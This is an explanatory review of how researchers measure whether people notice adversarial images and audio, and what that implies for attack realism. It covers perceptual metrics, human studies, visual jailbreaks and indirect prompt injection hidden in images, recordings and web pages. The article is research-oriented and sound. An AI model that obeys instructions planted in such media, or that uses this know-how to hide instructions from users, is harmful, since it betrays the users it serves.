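# Whether people notice adversarial images and audio: how it is measured and what it says about an attack's realism

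## Adversarial media, prompt injection and the person who might notice

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or unwanted output. It may be a photograph that an image classifier labels as the wrong animal, or a voice recording that a program transcribes as a sentence nobody spoke. The attacker usually starts with an ordinary picture or recording, called the carrier, and adds a change called the adversarial perturbation. Since 2023, researchers have used the same technique against chatbots that accept pictures and sound, where the altered file can contain an instruction for the chatbot to follow.

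Papers in this field very often state that people cannot notice the change. Some tested this with viewers or listeners, and others assumed it. Readers also tend to take the statement as evidence that the attack is realistic, since a person who notices a doctored file can decline to use it. That inference holds only if a person is in a position to notice the change, which varies a lot between kinds of attack.

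### Pictures and sounds as numbers

A computer stores a digital image as a grid of pixels. In the common 8-bit format, each greyscale pixel is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and each colour pixel is three such numbers, for red, green and blue. A colour picture 224 pixels on a side, a typical size for image classifiers, contains 150,528 numbers. The smallest change the format can record in any of them is one step, or 1/255 of the full range.

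A sound recording is a waveform, a list of air pressure measurements taken over time. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) worked with speech at 16,000 measurements (samples) per second, each a signed 16-bit number between −32,768 and 32,767. Five seconds of this speech is 80,000 numbers.

Engineers compare sound levels in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale. For two amplitudes a and b, the difference in decibels is 20 × log₁₀(a/b), so a sound with ten times the amplitude of another is 20 dB above it. A decibel figure therefore needs a reference level. Carlini and Wagner compared the highest peak of the perturbation with the highest peak of the carrier. Their perturbations averaged −31 dB, which corresponds to a peak amplitude roughly one thirty-fifth of the carrier's. They likened this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking.

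The waveform shows how strong a sound is at each moment but gives little idea of its pitch, which analysts study with a spectrogram. To make one, software cuts the recording into short overlapping windows, calculates the energy at each frequency in each window, and plots the results with time on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical axis. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, analysed their recordings this way because a loud sound can mask a fainter one close to it in pitch. One perturbation can therefore be much easier to hear than another with the same peak amplitude.

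### How a small change alters the output

It is not obvious that a change of one step in 255 should matter to a model. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs only multiplication and addition. Take the simplest kind of model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Write the input as x, the weights as w and the perturbation as η. The new score is

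w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

so the perturbation shifts the score by w·η. Now suppose that no single number may move by more than ε. The shift is largest if every number with a positive weight goes up by ε and every number with a negative weight goes down by ε. With n numbers and weights of average size m, the score then moves by ε × m × n.

The shift in the score grows with n, the number of values in the picture, even though the change to each pixel stays the same size. If the weights average 0.01 in size and every number in the 224-pixel picture moves by one step, each contributes about 0.00004 to the score on average, and all 150,528 together contribute nearly 6. A modern network is not a plain weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks behave enough like one for the same thing to happen. They changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier of the time,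 with a perturbation about the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

Random noise has no such effect, because its individual changes mostly cancel out. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reports that a classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right under random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable. Directed perturbations with about one-sixteenth of that spread reduced accuracy to zero. A model's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how visible a perturbation is to a person.

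Finding the right direction takes some knowledge of the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's internals, including its weights, and can calculate which way to change each number. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe the outputs.

### How "too small to see" became part of the definition

Adversarial examples have involved human perception since Szegedy and colleagues coined the term. They mainly wanted to show an odd property of neural networks, that two pictures which ought to get the same label could get different ones, rather than to deceive anyone. To show this, they needed pairs whose correct label was beyond dispute, so they used pairs that look identical to a person.

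The abstract calls the perturbation "hardly perceptible", while the introduction calls it "imperceptible". As evidence, the paper gives printed pictures, a link to larger versions, and the average distortion per pixel, but no test with viewers. Later papers nonetheless repeated the claim as settled. For example, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) described the same perturbations as indistinguishable to humans.

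Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant looked at three handwritten digits, some of them altered, and was asked whether each was a digit and, if so, which one. Participants correctly identified 95.3% of the unaltered digits, 90% of those with up to about 14% of their pixels changed, and 71% of those with more changed. The researchers concluded from this that humans "cannot perceive the perturbation".

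The questions cannot support that conclusion, because the researchers tested whether the digit stayed legible and never asked anyone whether it looked altered. A person can read a 7 covered in specks and still see the specks. The attack typically set about 32 of the 784 pixels to full brightness, and the researchers call these additions speckles.

By 2018 the assumption that adversarial changes are imperceptible had spread from neural network research into computer security, where it implies that an attacker must be stealthy. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reviewed the large body of work on defences against small perturbations. Many of those papers took the need for stealth for granted and used a cap on the size of the change as a stand-in for human perception, yet the perturbations in the newer papers were usually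 large enough to see. Gilmer and colleagues then looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make a change that nobody could tell from the original, and found no compelling case. Attackers would often gain something from a fainter change, such as deniability or more time before discovery, but could manage without it. People who illegally stream a boxing match, for example, need to get past an automated copyright filter, but their audience will tolerate odd cropping.

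That search predates chatbots that accept pictures and sound, so its findings may not hold for them. It shows that the requirement came from how researchers first posed the problem, and that the security rationale came later. Gilmer and colleagues preferred a broader definition, in which an adversarial example is any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles anything. The narrower idea has lasted nonetheless. *SoK* (2024), a systematisation of research on adversarial examples, notes that the field historically studied changes that people cannot distinguish or that preserve the content, and only recently began to include inputs that merely avoid suspicion. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces adversarial examples with two pictures that seem identical to people.

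Audio researchers took from image research both a way to measure perturbations and the assumption that small ones go unnoticed. Image researchers had mostly settled on measuring a perturbation by the largest change to any one pixel, and Carlini and Wagner did the same for sound, using the largest change to any one sample. They granted that the measure might not be perfect, but reasoned that a small enough perturbation would be imperceptible, and they invited readers to listen for themselves. A year later Qin and colleagues, including Carlini, reported that people could hear those perturbations. In their view, a small maximum change is enough to hide a perturbation in a picture but not in a recording. For the claim about pictures they cited Szegedy and colleagues, who had not tested it on anyone.

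### Who is there to notice

Early attacks aimed at misclassification, making a model assign the wrong label to a picture or the wrong words to a recording. Whether a bystander matters depends on where the model is running. Gilmer and colleagues considered an attacker who tries to control a voice assistant in somebody's home with a doctored voicemail or television advertisement. The audio has to seem innocent only if someone is in the room and listening. Even then, the assistant may confirm the order aloud, and an attacker who doesn't mind that reply has little reason to worry about how the original audio sounds.

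Language models that accept images and audio brought two further kinds of attack, and the difference between them is who the attacker is.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who supplies an input that gets a chatbot to comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) did this with images. Some started as a photograph of a panda, with a limit on how much any pixel could change, and others started as random noise, with no limit. A square of coloured static works as well for the attacker as a panda, because the only person looking at the image is the one who made it. A limit on visible change in a jailbreak paper may therefore help in comparing the result with earlier work, but it adds very little to the realism of the attack.

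In indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in material that the user, or a program acting for the user, will later give to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for*. They explain that an application which feeds retrieved documents to a language model blurs the line between data and instructions, because the model receives both as input and may treat a sentence in a web page as an order. They found that the chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser would follow instructions in text that was invisible to the person reading the page. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, guidance from a non-profit body for software security, describes a similar scenario in which a user asks for a summary of a web page and hidden instructions on it lead the model to leak the private conversation.

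Greshake and colleagues also constructed an example with the prompt in an image. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, used adversarial perturbations to blend instructions into images and recordings. In their scenario, an attacker emails a photograph or sends a voice message, and the user passes it to a chatbot with an innocent question. Here the attack has to get past the user, who may look at the photograph or play the message first and could be put off by a visible smear or a burst of hiss.

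Bagdasaryan and colleagues set no limit on the size of the perturbation and left making it imperceptible to future research, although they observed that some of their altered pictures looked as if they just had an image-processing fault. They also pointed out that in the version of the attack meant to steer a whole conversation, the model's first reply contains the planted instruction. The user could therefore notice the attack even if the perturbation were invisible.

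The user also can't always look or listen. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed their audio attack, AudioHijack, for a user who is present, so they required strong concealment. But one of their scenarios involves a software agent that fetches recordings from web pages and messages by itself, without the user's awareness. Nobody hears the file before the model processes it, so at that moment it makes no difference how noticeable the attack is.

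Evaluating the claim that people cannot notice an attack therefore requires knowing who would have to fail to notice, and what they would have to miss. The claim could mean that the change is imperceptible, so that people cannot find it even with the original beside it, or only that the file is plausible, so that a suspicious person still accepts it as natural. It also matters how large the change is on a scale related to human sight or hearing, what people report when a researcher asks them, and whether anyone sees or hears the file before the model acts on it.

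## Deciding who would have to notice, and what

Szegedy and colleagues wanted pictures that look identical to the originals, while Papernot and colleagues produced digits that were merely legible. At least three other standards fall between these two. The standard an attacker has to meet depends on who comes across the file and what they are doing at the time.

### Five standards, from strictest to loosest

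The strictest standard is imperceptibility, which requires that people cannot tell an altered image or recording from the unaltered reference when they compare the two directly. An image is a good candidate if no pixel value has changed by more than 1 on the 0–255 scale, but only a test with viewers can confirm it. For audio, Qin and colleagues shaped their perturbations to hide beneath louder sounds in the recording. The results narrowly failed the standard, because listeners who compared them directly with the clean versions preferred the clean ones 66% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

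A file is inconspicuous if a person who lacks the reference and is busy with an ordinary task notices nothing odd. Gilmer and colleagues mention shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel as a change that people would find subtle. Somebody flicking between the two versions would probably see the picture jump, but the shifted copy looks normal by itself. The usual example in sound is a song with a faint command mixed into it. In a survey of attacks on speech systems, also titled *SoK*, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) call such recordings "clean". They contrast them with "noise", which listeners hear but cannot interpret, and with "inaudible" attacks, which use ultrasound that a microphone picks up but people cannot hear. Their "clean" class does not distinguish listeners who have the original from those who don't, so it includes both Qin and colleagues' recordings and commands hidden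 in pop songs.

A plausible file can have a noticeable fault, as long as someone looking for tampering would find an innocent explanation for it. Some of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' pictures might pass, since they looked like the result of an image-processing error. *SirenAttack* (2019) reports a similar effect for sound. The researchers played altered voice commands to 200 native English speakers recruited through Mechanical Turk, and asked whether they heard anything abnormal and where any noise came from. About half heard noise: 38.5% chose "a little noisy" and 10.5% chose "noisy". But only 4.5% and 2.5% respectively thought the noise came from the sample itself rather than a loudspeaker or another source. This suggests that listeners may attribute audible faults to innocent causes, although the questions were about noise, not tampering.

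An attack is unintelligible if people notice it but can't make out the instruction in it. The square of coloured static that Qi and colleagues used is an example. For sound, *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) reports a study in which participants heard altered clips through a loudspeaker. They called 71.58% of the clips noisy and 13.16% normal, and thought the remaining 15.26% had speech in the background. Anyone who reported speech had to write down the words and then heard the clip again. Even so, participants recognised only 3.68% of the commands.

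The loosest standard is that people can still recognise the file's content. The speckled digits in Papernot and colleagues' study met it. So did most of the recordings in *Did you hear that?* (2018), where 23 people labelled 1,500 altered clips and gave the original label 89% of the time. The researchers took this to mean that the added noise had not affected the listeners. But as with the digits, people may have noticed the noise and still given the original label.

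Of the five tests, only the strictest guarantees that a file also passes every weaker one, and only if the reference itself suits its setting. If people cannot tell a file from its reference, the file is also recognisable, nobody can make out a hidden instruction in it, and it is as inconspicuous and plausible as the reference. But a song played to a bank's telephone line is odd whether or not it has a command in it, so a file that sounds identical to that song is odd there too.

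Lower down, the implications fail in both directions:

- A busy person may miss a flaw that somebody looking for tampering would find, so an inconspicuous file need not be plausible. A crackling voice message may be perfectly plausible and still attract attention.
- An attacker who creates a natural-looking picture from scratch meets both of those standards without preserving any original content.
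- A photograph with a legible instruction printed across it is still recognisable as the same photograph.

A result for one standard therefore can't be treated as a result for another, and a study should report which standards its participants could judge.

### The people who might stand in the way

The table matches the people who might encounter an altered file with the standard that an attacker would have to meet.

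| Who encounters the file | What they do with it | Standard for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A user who is the attacker | Makes the file and submits it | None |
| A user who is the victim | Looks or listens, then passes it to a model | Inconspicuous; imperceptible if the user also has the original |
| A bystander | Sees or hears it while doing something else | Inconspicuous, or possibly just unintelligible |
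| A willing audience | Wants the content and tolerates the alteration | Recognisable |
| A content moderator | Checks it against the rules of a platform | Depends on what breaks the rules |
| A trained fraud investigator | Looks for tampering, perhaps with software | Plausible, and able to survive analysis of the signal |
| Nobody | | None |

The entry for the bystander is uncertain because there is very little evidence. Gilmer and colleagues asked how much less suspicious a person would find an almost clean recording than a brief, unintelligible noise. They thought the answer would depend on the surroundings and left the question open. For example, a burst of static may not seem suspicious if it comes from a television in the next room.

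The willing audience includes viewers of a pirated boxing match and people who want to keep a conversation private. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) describes an attack that removes quiet components of speech that the human brain tends to ignore but transcription software relies on. The researchers had in mind dissidents whose phone calls are under mass surveillance. The two people on the call have to understand each other, but it does not matter if they notice that the line sounds strange.

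Content moderators are the most complicated case. Gilmer and colleagues describe one attacker who posts compromising pictures of somebody to harass them, and another who wants to get objectionable material onto a social network. Both have to get past an automated filter while keeping the content recognisable. A moderator who then looks at the picture will see the offending content and remove it, so making the perturbation fainter doesn't help the attacker. If the picture is innocent and the perturbation contains an instruction for a model, the moderator would have to notice the perturbation itself. The attacker then needs the file to be inconspicuous, or plausible if moderators are checking for tampering.

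For the last row, Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition. The thief can hold anything in front of the camera. An attacker has the same freedom wherever a model fetches and processes files with no person present.

These roles can also overlap. At a guarded entrance with a face recognition camera, an attacker on a banned list has to defeat the camera and avoid the guard's suspicion. The guard doesn't know what the attacker normally looks like, so any disguise will do if it looks like a real person's uncovered face. Without a guard, the disguise only has to defeat the camera.

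### Why plausibility may be the better test for a trained listener

Travers and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* that imperceptibility, the goal of most audio papers, is the wrong target. They studied voice authentication, in which a system checks a speaker's identity by their voice, and considered a defender who may examine a suspicious recording with some care.

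Their first objection is that nobody can verify imperceptibility. What a person hears depends on the listener, the equipment and the volume, so an experiment would have to cover every combination of these to support a claim about people in general. A perturbation that goes unheard through laptop speakers might be obvious to someone with good headphones who turns the sound up.

Travers and colleagues also think that an attacker doesn't need imperceptibility, because an attacker only has to avoid easy detection by a human listener and real attackers prefer not to do unnecessary work. They therefore propose plausibility, which requires a listener to accept the recording as one that could naturally have occurred in the application under attack. They count every imperceptible perturbation as plausible, but not the other way round. Insisting on imperceptibility therefore means a tighter constraint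 and more computation, with no benefit to the attacker unless it makes detection less likely.

Plausibility also varies with the listener and the equipment, but the application limits what a researcher has to test. For example, a bank could recruit people like its own investigators and play them the kind of recordings its telephone line receives. Researchers can still measure imperceptibility under stated conditions, and one good experiment can refute a claim of imperceptibility. The objection to imperceptibility only rules out the unqualified claim that "humans cannot hear" a perturbation.

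Travers and colleagues tested the idea on Mechanical Turk. They recruited 150 people, trained them with just six clips, and asked them to judge whether recordings were normal or abnormal. They kept the answers of 119. One of the attacks was Devil's Whisper, which hides voice commands in songs and which the survey by Abdullah and colleagues had listed as "clean". Participants called its recordings abnormal in 93.7% of cases.

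Both descriptions can be right. In voice authentication the system expects a person speaking, so any song is out of place, with or without a hidden command. Participants could therefore answer correctly without hearing the perturbation. Travers and colleagues intended this, since they were interested in recordings whose carrier is unrelated to the application. But the 93.7% is close to worthless as evidence about the perturbation, and it is not the rate at which people would detect Devil's Whisper in a living room where music is already playing.

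Participants were clearly much more suspicious of the songs than of harmless clips with noise in them, but they still called the harmless clips abnormal 46.22% of the time. An investigator who worked this way would catch the attack but also send the fraud department many false alarms. Travers and colleagues concluded that imperceptibility is unnecessary and also hard to achieve, because minimal training is enough for detection. The study supports the claim about minimal training for attacks that use an unsuitable carrier, but it does not establish that six clips would teach anyone to hear a faint perturbation in an ordinary voice recording.

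Travers and colleagues also point out that a defender can inspect the signal as well as listen to it, for example by plotting a spectrogram or running the file through detection software. This may reveal a perturbation that nobody hears. They rank attacks from overt through covert to surreptitious, and reserve "surreptitious" for those that get past both the listener and the inspection. A listening test alone therefore can't show that an attack would get past a trained investigator, although papers sometimes use "undetectable" as if it meant the same as "inaudible".

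### How often an attacker needs an indistinguishable change

Gilmer and colleagues approached the question from the attacker's side. They sorted attackers by what the rules of the situation allow them to submit:

1. An indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives a starting file and may only make changes that a person could not detect.
2. A content-preserving perturbation: the attacker receives a starting file and may change it in any way that leaves its content intact.
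3. A non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that looks or sounds real to a person.
4. A content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that delivers a certain kind of content, such as an advertisement in a spam email.
5. An unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything.

Only the first two involve a starting file. In the other three, the attacker can build the input from scratch, as spammers do with picture attachments, so there is no original to measure the changes against.

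Papers on defences nearly always used another set of rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen file and may change it only by a small, fixed amount. Gilmer and colleagues examined the real-world scenarios used in these papers to justify the restriction, and found that the attacker in each would have a better option. The most common scenario was a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car misreads it. An attacker who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any weather, and a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

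Several of the other scenarios fail because a person would later look at the image. One paper suggested altering a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount than the one written. A bank teller who looks at the image will see the mismatch and reverse the payment, so an attacker would do better with an ordinary forgery that fools the teller. A number plate designed to confuse a traffic camera would get the wrong driver fined, but that driver can contest the fine, and then somebody examines the photograph. In both cases, a change too faint for a person to see is a disadvantage to the attacker, because the person reads the true amount or number.

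An attacker may not need to change the input. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Any model that makes errors is vulnerable. Many of the defences they reviewed made errors on unaltered inputs more frequent, which made this attack easier.

They also ran a small experiment on the strongest defence then known against small changes to handwritten digits. When they altered only the background of each picture, the defended model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also produced an error, after a median of six tries. Anyone would notice these changes and still be able to read the digit, so the defence offered no protection under the loosest of the five standards.

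This case is persuasive but has limits. Gilmer and colleagues describe their scenarios as sketches, and failing to find an example in 2018 does not show that none exists. Later research gives them some support. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues studied the gap between research and practice with people from industry and could not identify a real attacker who calculates perturbations the way researchers do. That finding is more about technique than about whether people notice attacks, and it predates the wide use of recent multimodal chatbots and agents.

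In indirect prompt injection, the attacker may have to get a picture past the user without raising suspicion, but the user normally sees only the attacker's version. Unless the picture is well known or the user took it, the user has no original to compare it with, so it only has to look inconspicuous. The newer attacks therefore give the attacker a reason to conceal the changes to some degree, but not to make the picture indistinguishable from the original.

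### Small changes as a test of the model

Researchers have spent a decade on indistinguishable changes, even though so few attackers need them. The best justification is that small changes make a well-defined test of a model, even where they poorly represent what an attacker would do. Several people hold both views. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of Gilmer and colleagues' paper, added a note to it defending research on small perturbations as basic research that may later help with security. He also contributed to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), which gives the fullest version of this justification.

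Researchers give three reasons for studying how well a model withstands adversarial inputs. The first is to defend a system against attackers. The second is to find out how a model behaves in the worst case. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, testing it on a million random inputs has less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an adversary who searches for failures may find it quickly. The third is to compare machines with people, who rarely change their answer because of a tiny alteration to a picture. The second and third reasons apply even if no attacker has a motive to go unnoticed.

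Testing a classifier requires known right answers, and keeping the change small helps provide them. Carlini and colleagues count an altered input x′ as a valid adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original input, D is some measure of the distance between the two, and ε is a small limit. They assume that a change within this limit doesn't alter the true label. If x is a picture of a cat, then x′ is too, so a computer can mark the model's answers on millions of altered pictures without a person looking at any of them. With larger changes, somebody would have to check that the original labels were still correct.

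The limit also makes claims about defences falsifiable, because a single counterexample can disprove the claim that a model withstands every change up to ε. A claim that it withstands "realistic attacks" is much harder to make precise. Carlini and colleagues accept that the restriction is highly artificial and that passing the test does not make a model secure. But they think a model that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions, because an attacker who is free to make large changes can also make small ones. *RobustBench* (2020), a standard benchmark for defences, likewise treats resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient.

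This reply succeeds as a defence of the research, although one of the original hopes for it had faded by 2018. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended small perturbations as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues observed that the best solutions had mostly trained models on the test itself and did not seem to carry over. The reply also doesn't support claims about what people notice. A cap on the size of the change may be an excellent way to keep the label fixed, yet still allow changes a viewer would easily notice or exclude changes a viewer would miss.

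A cap on how much the attacker may change the input is also much less helpful for injection attacks. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why the cap made sense for classifiers. The right answer there depends on the picture, so if an attacker replaces a cat with a dog and the model says "dog", the model has made no mistake. With a jailbreak, the model should not produce the harmful output whatever the input is, so there is no correct label to preserve and no natural limit on the attacker. They describe prompt injection as unbounded too. A chatbot should not obey a stranger's instruction in a picture, whether the picture shows a panda or static.

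An injection paper that limits its perturbations to a few steps out of 255 therefore needs another reason for the limit, such as a user who will look at the picture first. Rando and colleagues ask researchers to state whether a paper is about real-world security or scientific understanding, and want reviewers to judge it accordingly. A paper that uses small changes to study a model doesn't need to test them on viewers, but if it claims that a user would not notice the changes, it needs evidence from people in that user's position.

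## Measuring the change in an image

Testing images on people takes time and money, so most papers instead report a number calculated from the original and altered images. The choice of metric matters because the same change can be tiny by one metric and very large by another.

### Adding up the changes to pixels

The simplest metrics are the Lp norms. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the changes to the individual numbers in a picture, then

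Lp = (|d₁|ᵖ + |d₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

With p = 2, the formula gives L2, the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and L∞ (L-infinity) is the size of that largest change. L0 counts how many values changed, and does not come from the formula in the same way.

L0 measures only how widespread a change is, and L∞ measures only how strong it is at its strongest point. L2 depends on both extent and strength. None of them depends on where the changes are, so shuffling the changes around the image leaves all three the same.

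Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the average squared change in decibels:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared change)

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. The "peak" is 255, the largest value the format allows, not the largest value in the particular image. For images of the same size, PSNR is L2 on a different scale, so it ranks changes in the same order and has the same weaknesses.

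The table gives these metrics for four alterations of a 224-pixel colour picture, assuming that no value is clipped at 0 or 255.

| Alteration | L0 (values changed) | L∞ | L2 | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves up or down by 8, at random | 150,528 | 8 | 3,104 | 30.07 dB |
| Every value moves up by 8 | 150,528 | 8 | 3,104 | 30.07 dB |
| Every value in one 16 × 16 square moves up by 112 | 768 | 112 | 3,104 | 30.07 dB |
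| A striped picture moves sideways by one pixel | 37,632 | 50 | 9,700 | 20.17 dB |

The first three have the same L2 because 150,528 × 8² and 768 × 112² both equal 9,633,792. The first is faint grain, the second makes the picture slightly brighter, and the third is an obvious blotch. L∞ distinguishes the blotch from the other two, but no metric in the table distinguishes the grain from the brightening. Even faint grain can still be noticeable. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) reports a survey in which people looking for alterations caught over 80% of those made with an L∞ limit of 8.

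The last row shows the reverse case. The picture has vertical stripes, each four pixels wide, that alternate between pixel values of 100 and 150. Shifting it by one pixel changes a quarter of the values by 50. The resulting L2 distance is three times that of the blotch, yet the shifted copy looks normal by itself.

### Why equal changes look different

People's sensitivity to contrast depends on how fine the pattern is. Vision scientists measure fineness as spatial frequency, the number of light–dark cycles in one degree of the field of view. Sensitivity is highest at a few cycles per degree and drops steeply for finer patterns. At around 50 or 60 cycles per degree, even black and white stripes merge into grey.

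On a typical desktop monitor seen from 60 cm, one degree of visual angle covers about 40 pixels. Grain that alternates from one pixel to the next has about 20 cycles per degree, well past the frequency at which the eye is most sensitive. A 16-pixel square is closer to one cycle per degree and much easier to see. If the viewer doubles the size of the picture, the same grain falls to 10 cycles per degree and becomes more visible, but a metric calculated from the file alone stays the same.

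Where a change falls in the image also matters, because texture hides noise that would show in a smooth sky. In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) compared an ordinary attack, which spreads its changes evenly, with a version confined to the busier parts of each picture. The confined version has to change the pixels it touches by more, but when 35 people saw each altered picture next to its original for five seconds, they called the pair identical far more often for that version. Göpfert and colleagues concluded that attacks which minimise an Lp norm are only "accidentally" hard to see.

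Sharp edges are an exception because changes along them are easy to spot, even though brightness varies a lot around them. Dutta and Zhang (2025), who designed a hard-to-see adversarial patch in *IAP*, therefore measured horizontal and vertical variation separately and used the smaller figure. Along a straight vertical edge, brightness varies a lot from left to right but hardly at all from top to bottom, so the smaller figure is low and the edge is treated as a place where people would notice a change. Grass varies in both directions, so it is treated as a good place to hide a change.

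Lp norms also treat the three colour channels alike, but people don't. On a standard monitor, raising the green value of a grey pixel by 8 changes its luminance about ten times as much as raising the blue value by 8. People also see fine detail less well in colour than in brightness, which is why JPEG files usually store colour at a lower resolution.

### The 2018 case against Lp norms

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argued in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. By their account, two images can look alike when the distance between them is large and look different when it is small.

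To show that images can look alike without a small Lp distance between them, they cited earlier work on small shifts and rotations. Two 32-by-32-pixel images still looked much like their originals after at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each had changed. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) repeats the argument and adds that, conversely, erasing a few important edges can greatly change what people see while keeping the Lp distance small.

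To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies, one for each norm, with 399 people in total. Each participant labelled 25 pictures that were all unaltered, all altered to fool a model, or all altered by a similar amount to mislead people as well. The table gives the share of correct labels.

| Pictures and size of the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool a model | Altered to mislead people too |
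|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, just under 5% of pixels changed on average (L0) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Small colour photographs, L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Small colour photographs, L∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The last column is strong evidence, because if people read a 3 where others read an 8, the two pictures do not look the same, however close they are in L0. The middle column is much weaker evidence because, as in the study by Papernot and colleagues that inspired it, the labels show only that people could read the digits. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that labelling was a proxy and that a study of whether attacks are inconspicuous would have to ask a different question.

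The limits were also generous. On the studies' scale of 0 to 1, an L∞ of 0.1 is 25.5 levels out of 255, about three times the change in the grain example. An L2 of 6 spread evenly over 3,072 values is roughly 28 levels each. The studies therefore show that those limits allow obvious changes, but not that a limit of one or two levels would. Sharif and colleagues accepted that lower limits might be sufficient, but pointed out that attacks might then stop working.

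### Metrics that try to imitate sight

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the two versions through a small window that moves across the picture. Within each window it combines brightness, contrast and structure, and the final score is the average over all windows. A score of 1 means that the versions are identical, and the lowest possible score is −1. The usual formula for one window is

SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + c₁)(2v₁₂ + c₂) / ((m₁² + m₂² + c₁)(v₁ + v₂ + c₂))

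where m₁ and m₂ are the average values in the two versions, v₁ and v₂ are their variances, and v₁₂ is their covariance, which is high if both versions have light and dark in the same places. The constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero, and for 8-bit pictures they are normally about 6.5 and 58.5.

The formula captures some of the effect of texture. The random grain from the earlier example adds 64 to the variance and barely changes the mean or the covariance. The score is then 58.5/122.5, or 0.48, in a perfectly flat sky and 0.98 in grass with a standard deviation of 40 levels. Brightening a mid-grey area by 8 levels scores above 0.99, so SSIM also distinguishes the grain from the brightening.

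But SSIM handles the blotch badly. With the usual 11-pixel window, only about 1.5% of the windows touch the 16-pixel square. Even if all of those scored zero, the average would be above 0.98, which is better than the grain would score on most photographs. SSIM also penalises harmless movement. Sharif and colleagues found that one of the slightly rotated pictures scored 0.36. A portrait of an actress scored 0.95 after her face was replaced with an actor's, while adding noise to the original portrait gave a lower score, 0.87, although it still showed the same person.

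Colour-difference measures convert each pixel to a colour space called Lab, which has one axis for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. Its designers spaced the colours so that pairs the same distance apart would look about equally different. The simplest measure is the straight-line distance between a pixel's original and altered colours. CIEDE2000, the version most common in recent papers, adds corrections for regions where the spacing is uneven. Unlike Lp norms, these measures account for some colour changes being easier to see than others. But they compare one pixel at a time, so an average over the picture doesn't reflect pattern or texture.

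The choice between these metrics can reverse a comparison. *Anti-I2V* (2026) describes a perturbation that protects photographs from being turned into fake videos, and applies part of it in Lab space. Of the six methods compared, this one had the lowest SSIM (0.80) and the second-lowest PSNR, but a middling score on LPIPS, a metric based on a neural network. *Anti-I2V* attributes the poor scores to the metrics and argues that people notice changes in Lab space less. That may well be right, but settling it requires a test with human viewers, because the metrics themselves are in dispute.

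LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, measures the distance between a network's internal features. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) set out the calculation in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*:

1. Feed both versions of the picture to an image classifier and record the outputs of its internal layers. At each position in a layer there is a list of numbers, one for each feature the layer responds to.
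2. Scale each list to length 1, so that only the mix of features counts and not their overall strength.
3. Divide by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, so that large layers do not swamp small ones.
4. Join everything into one long vector for each version and take the L2 distance between the two vectors.

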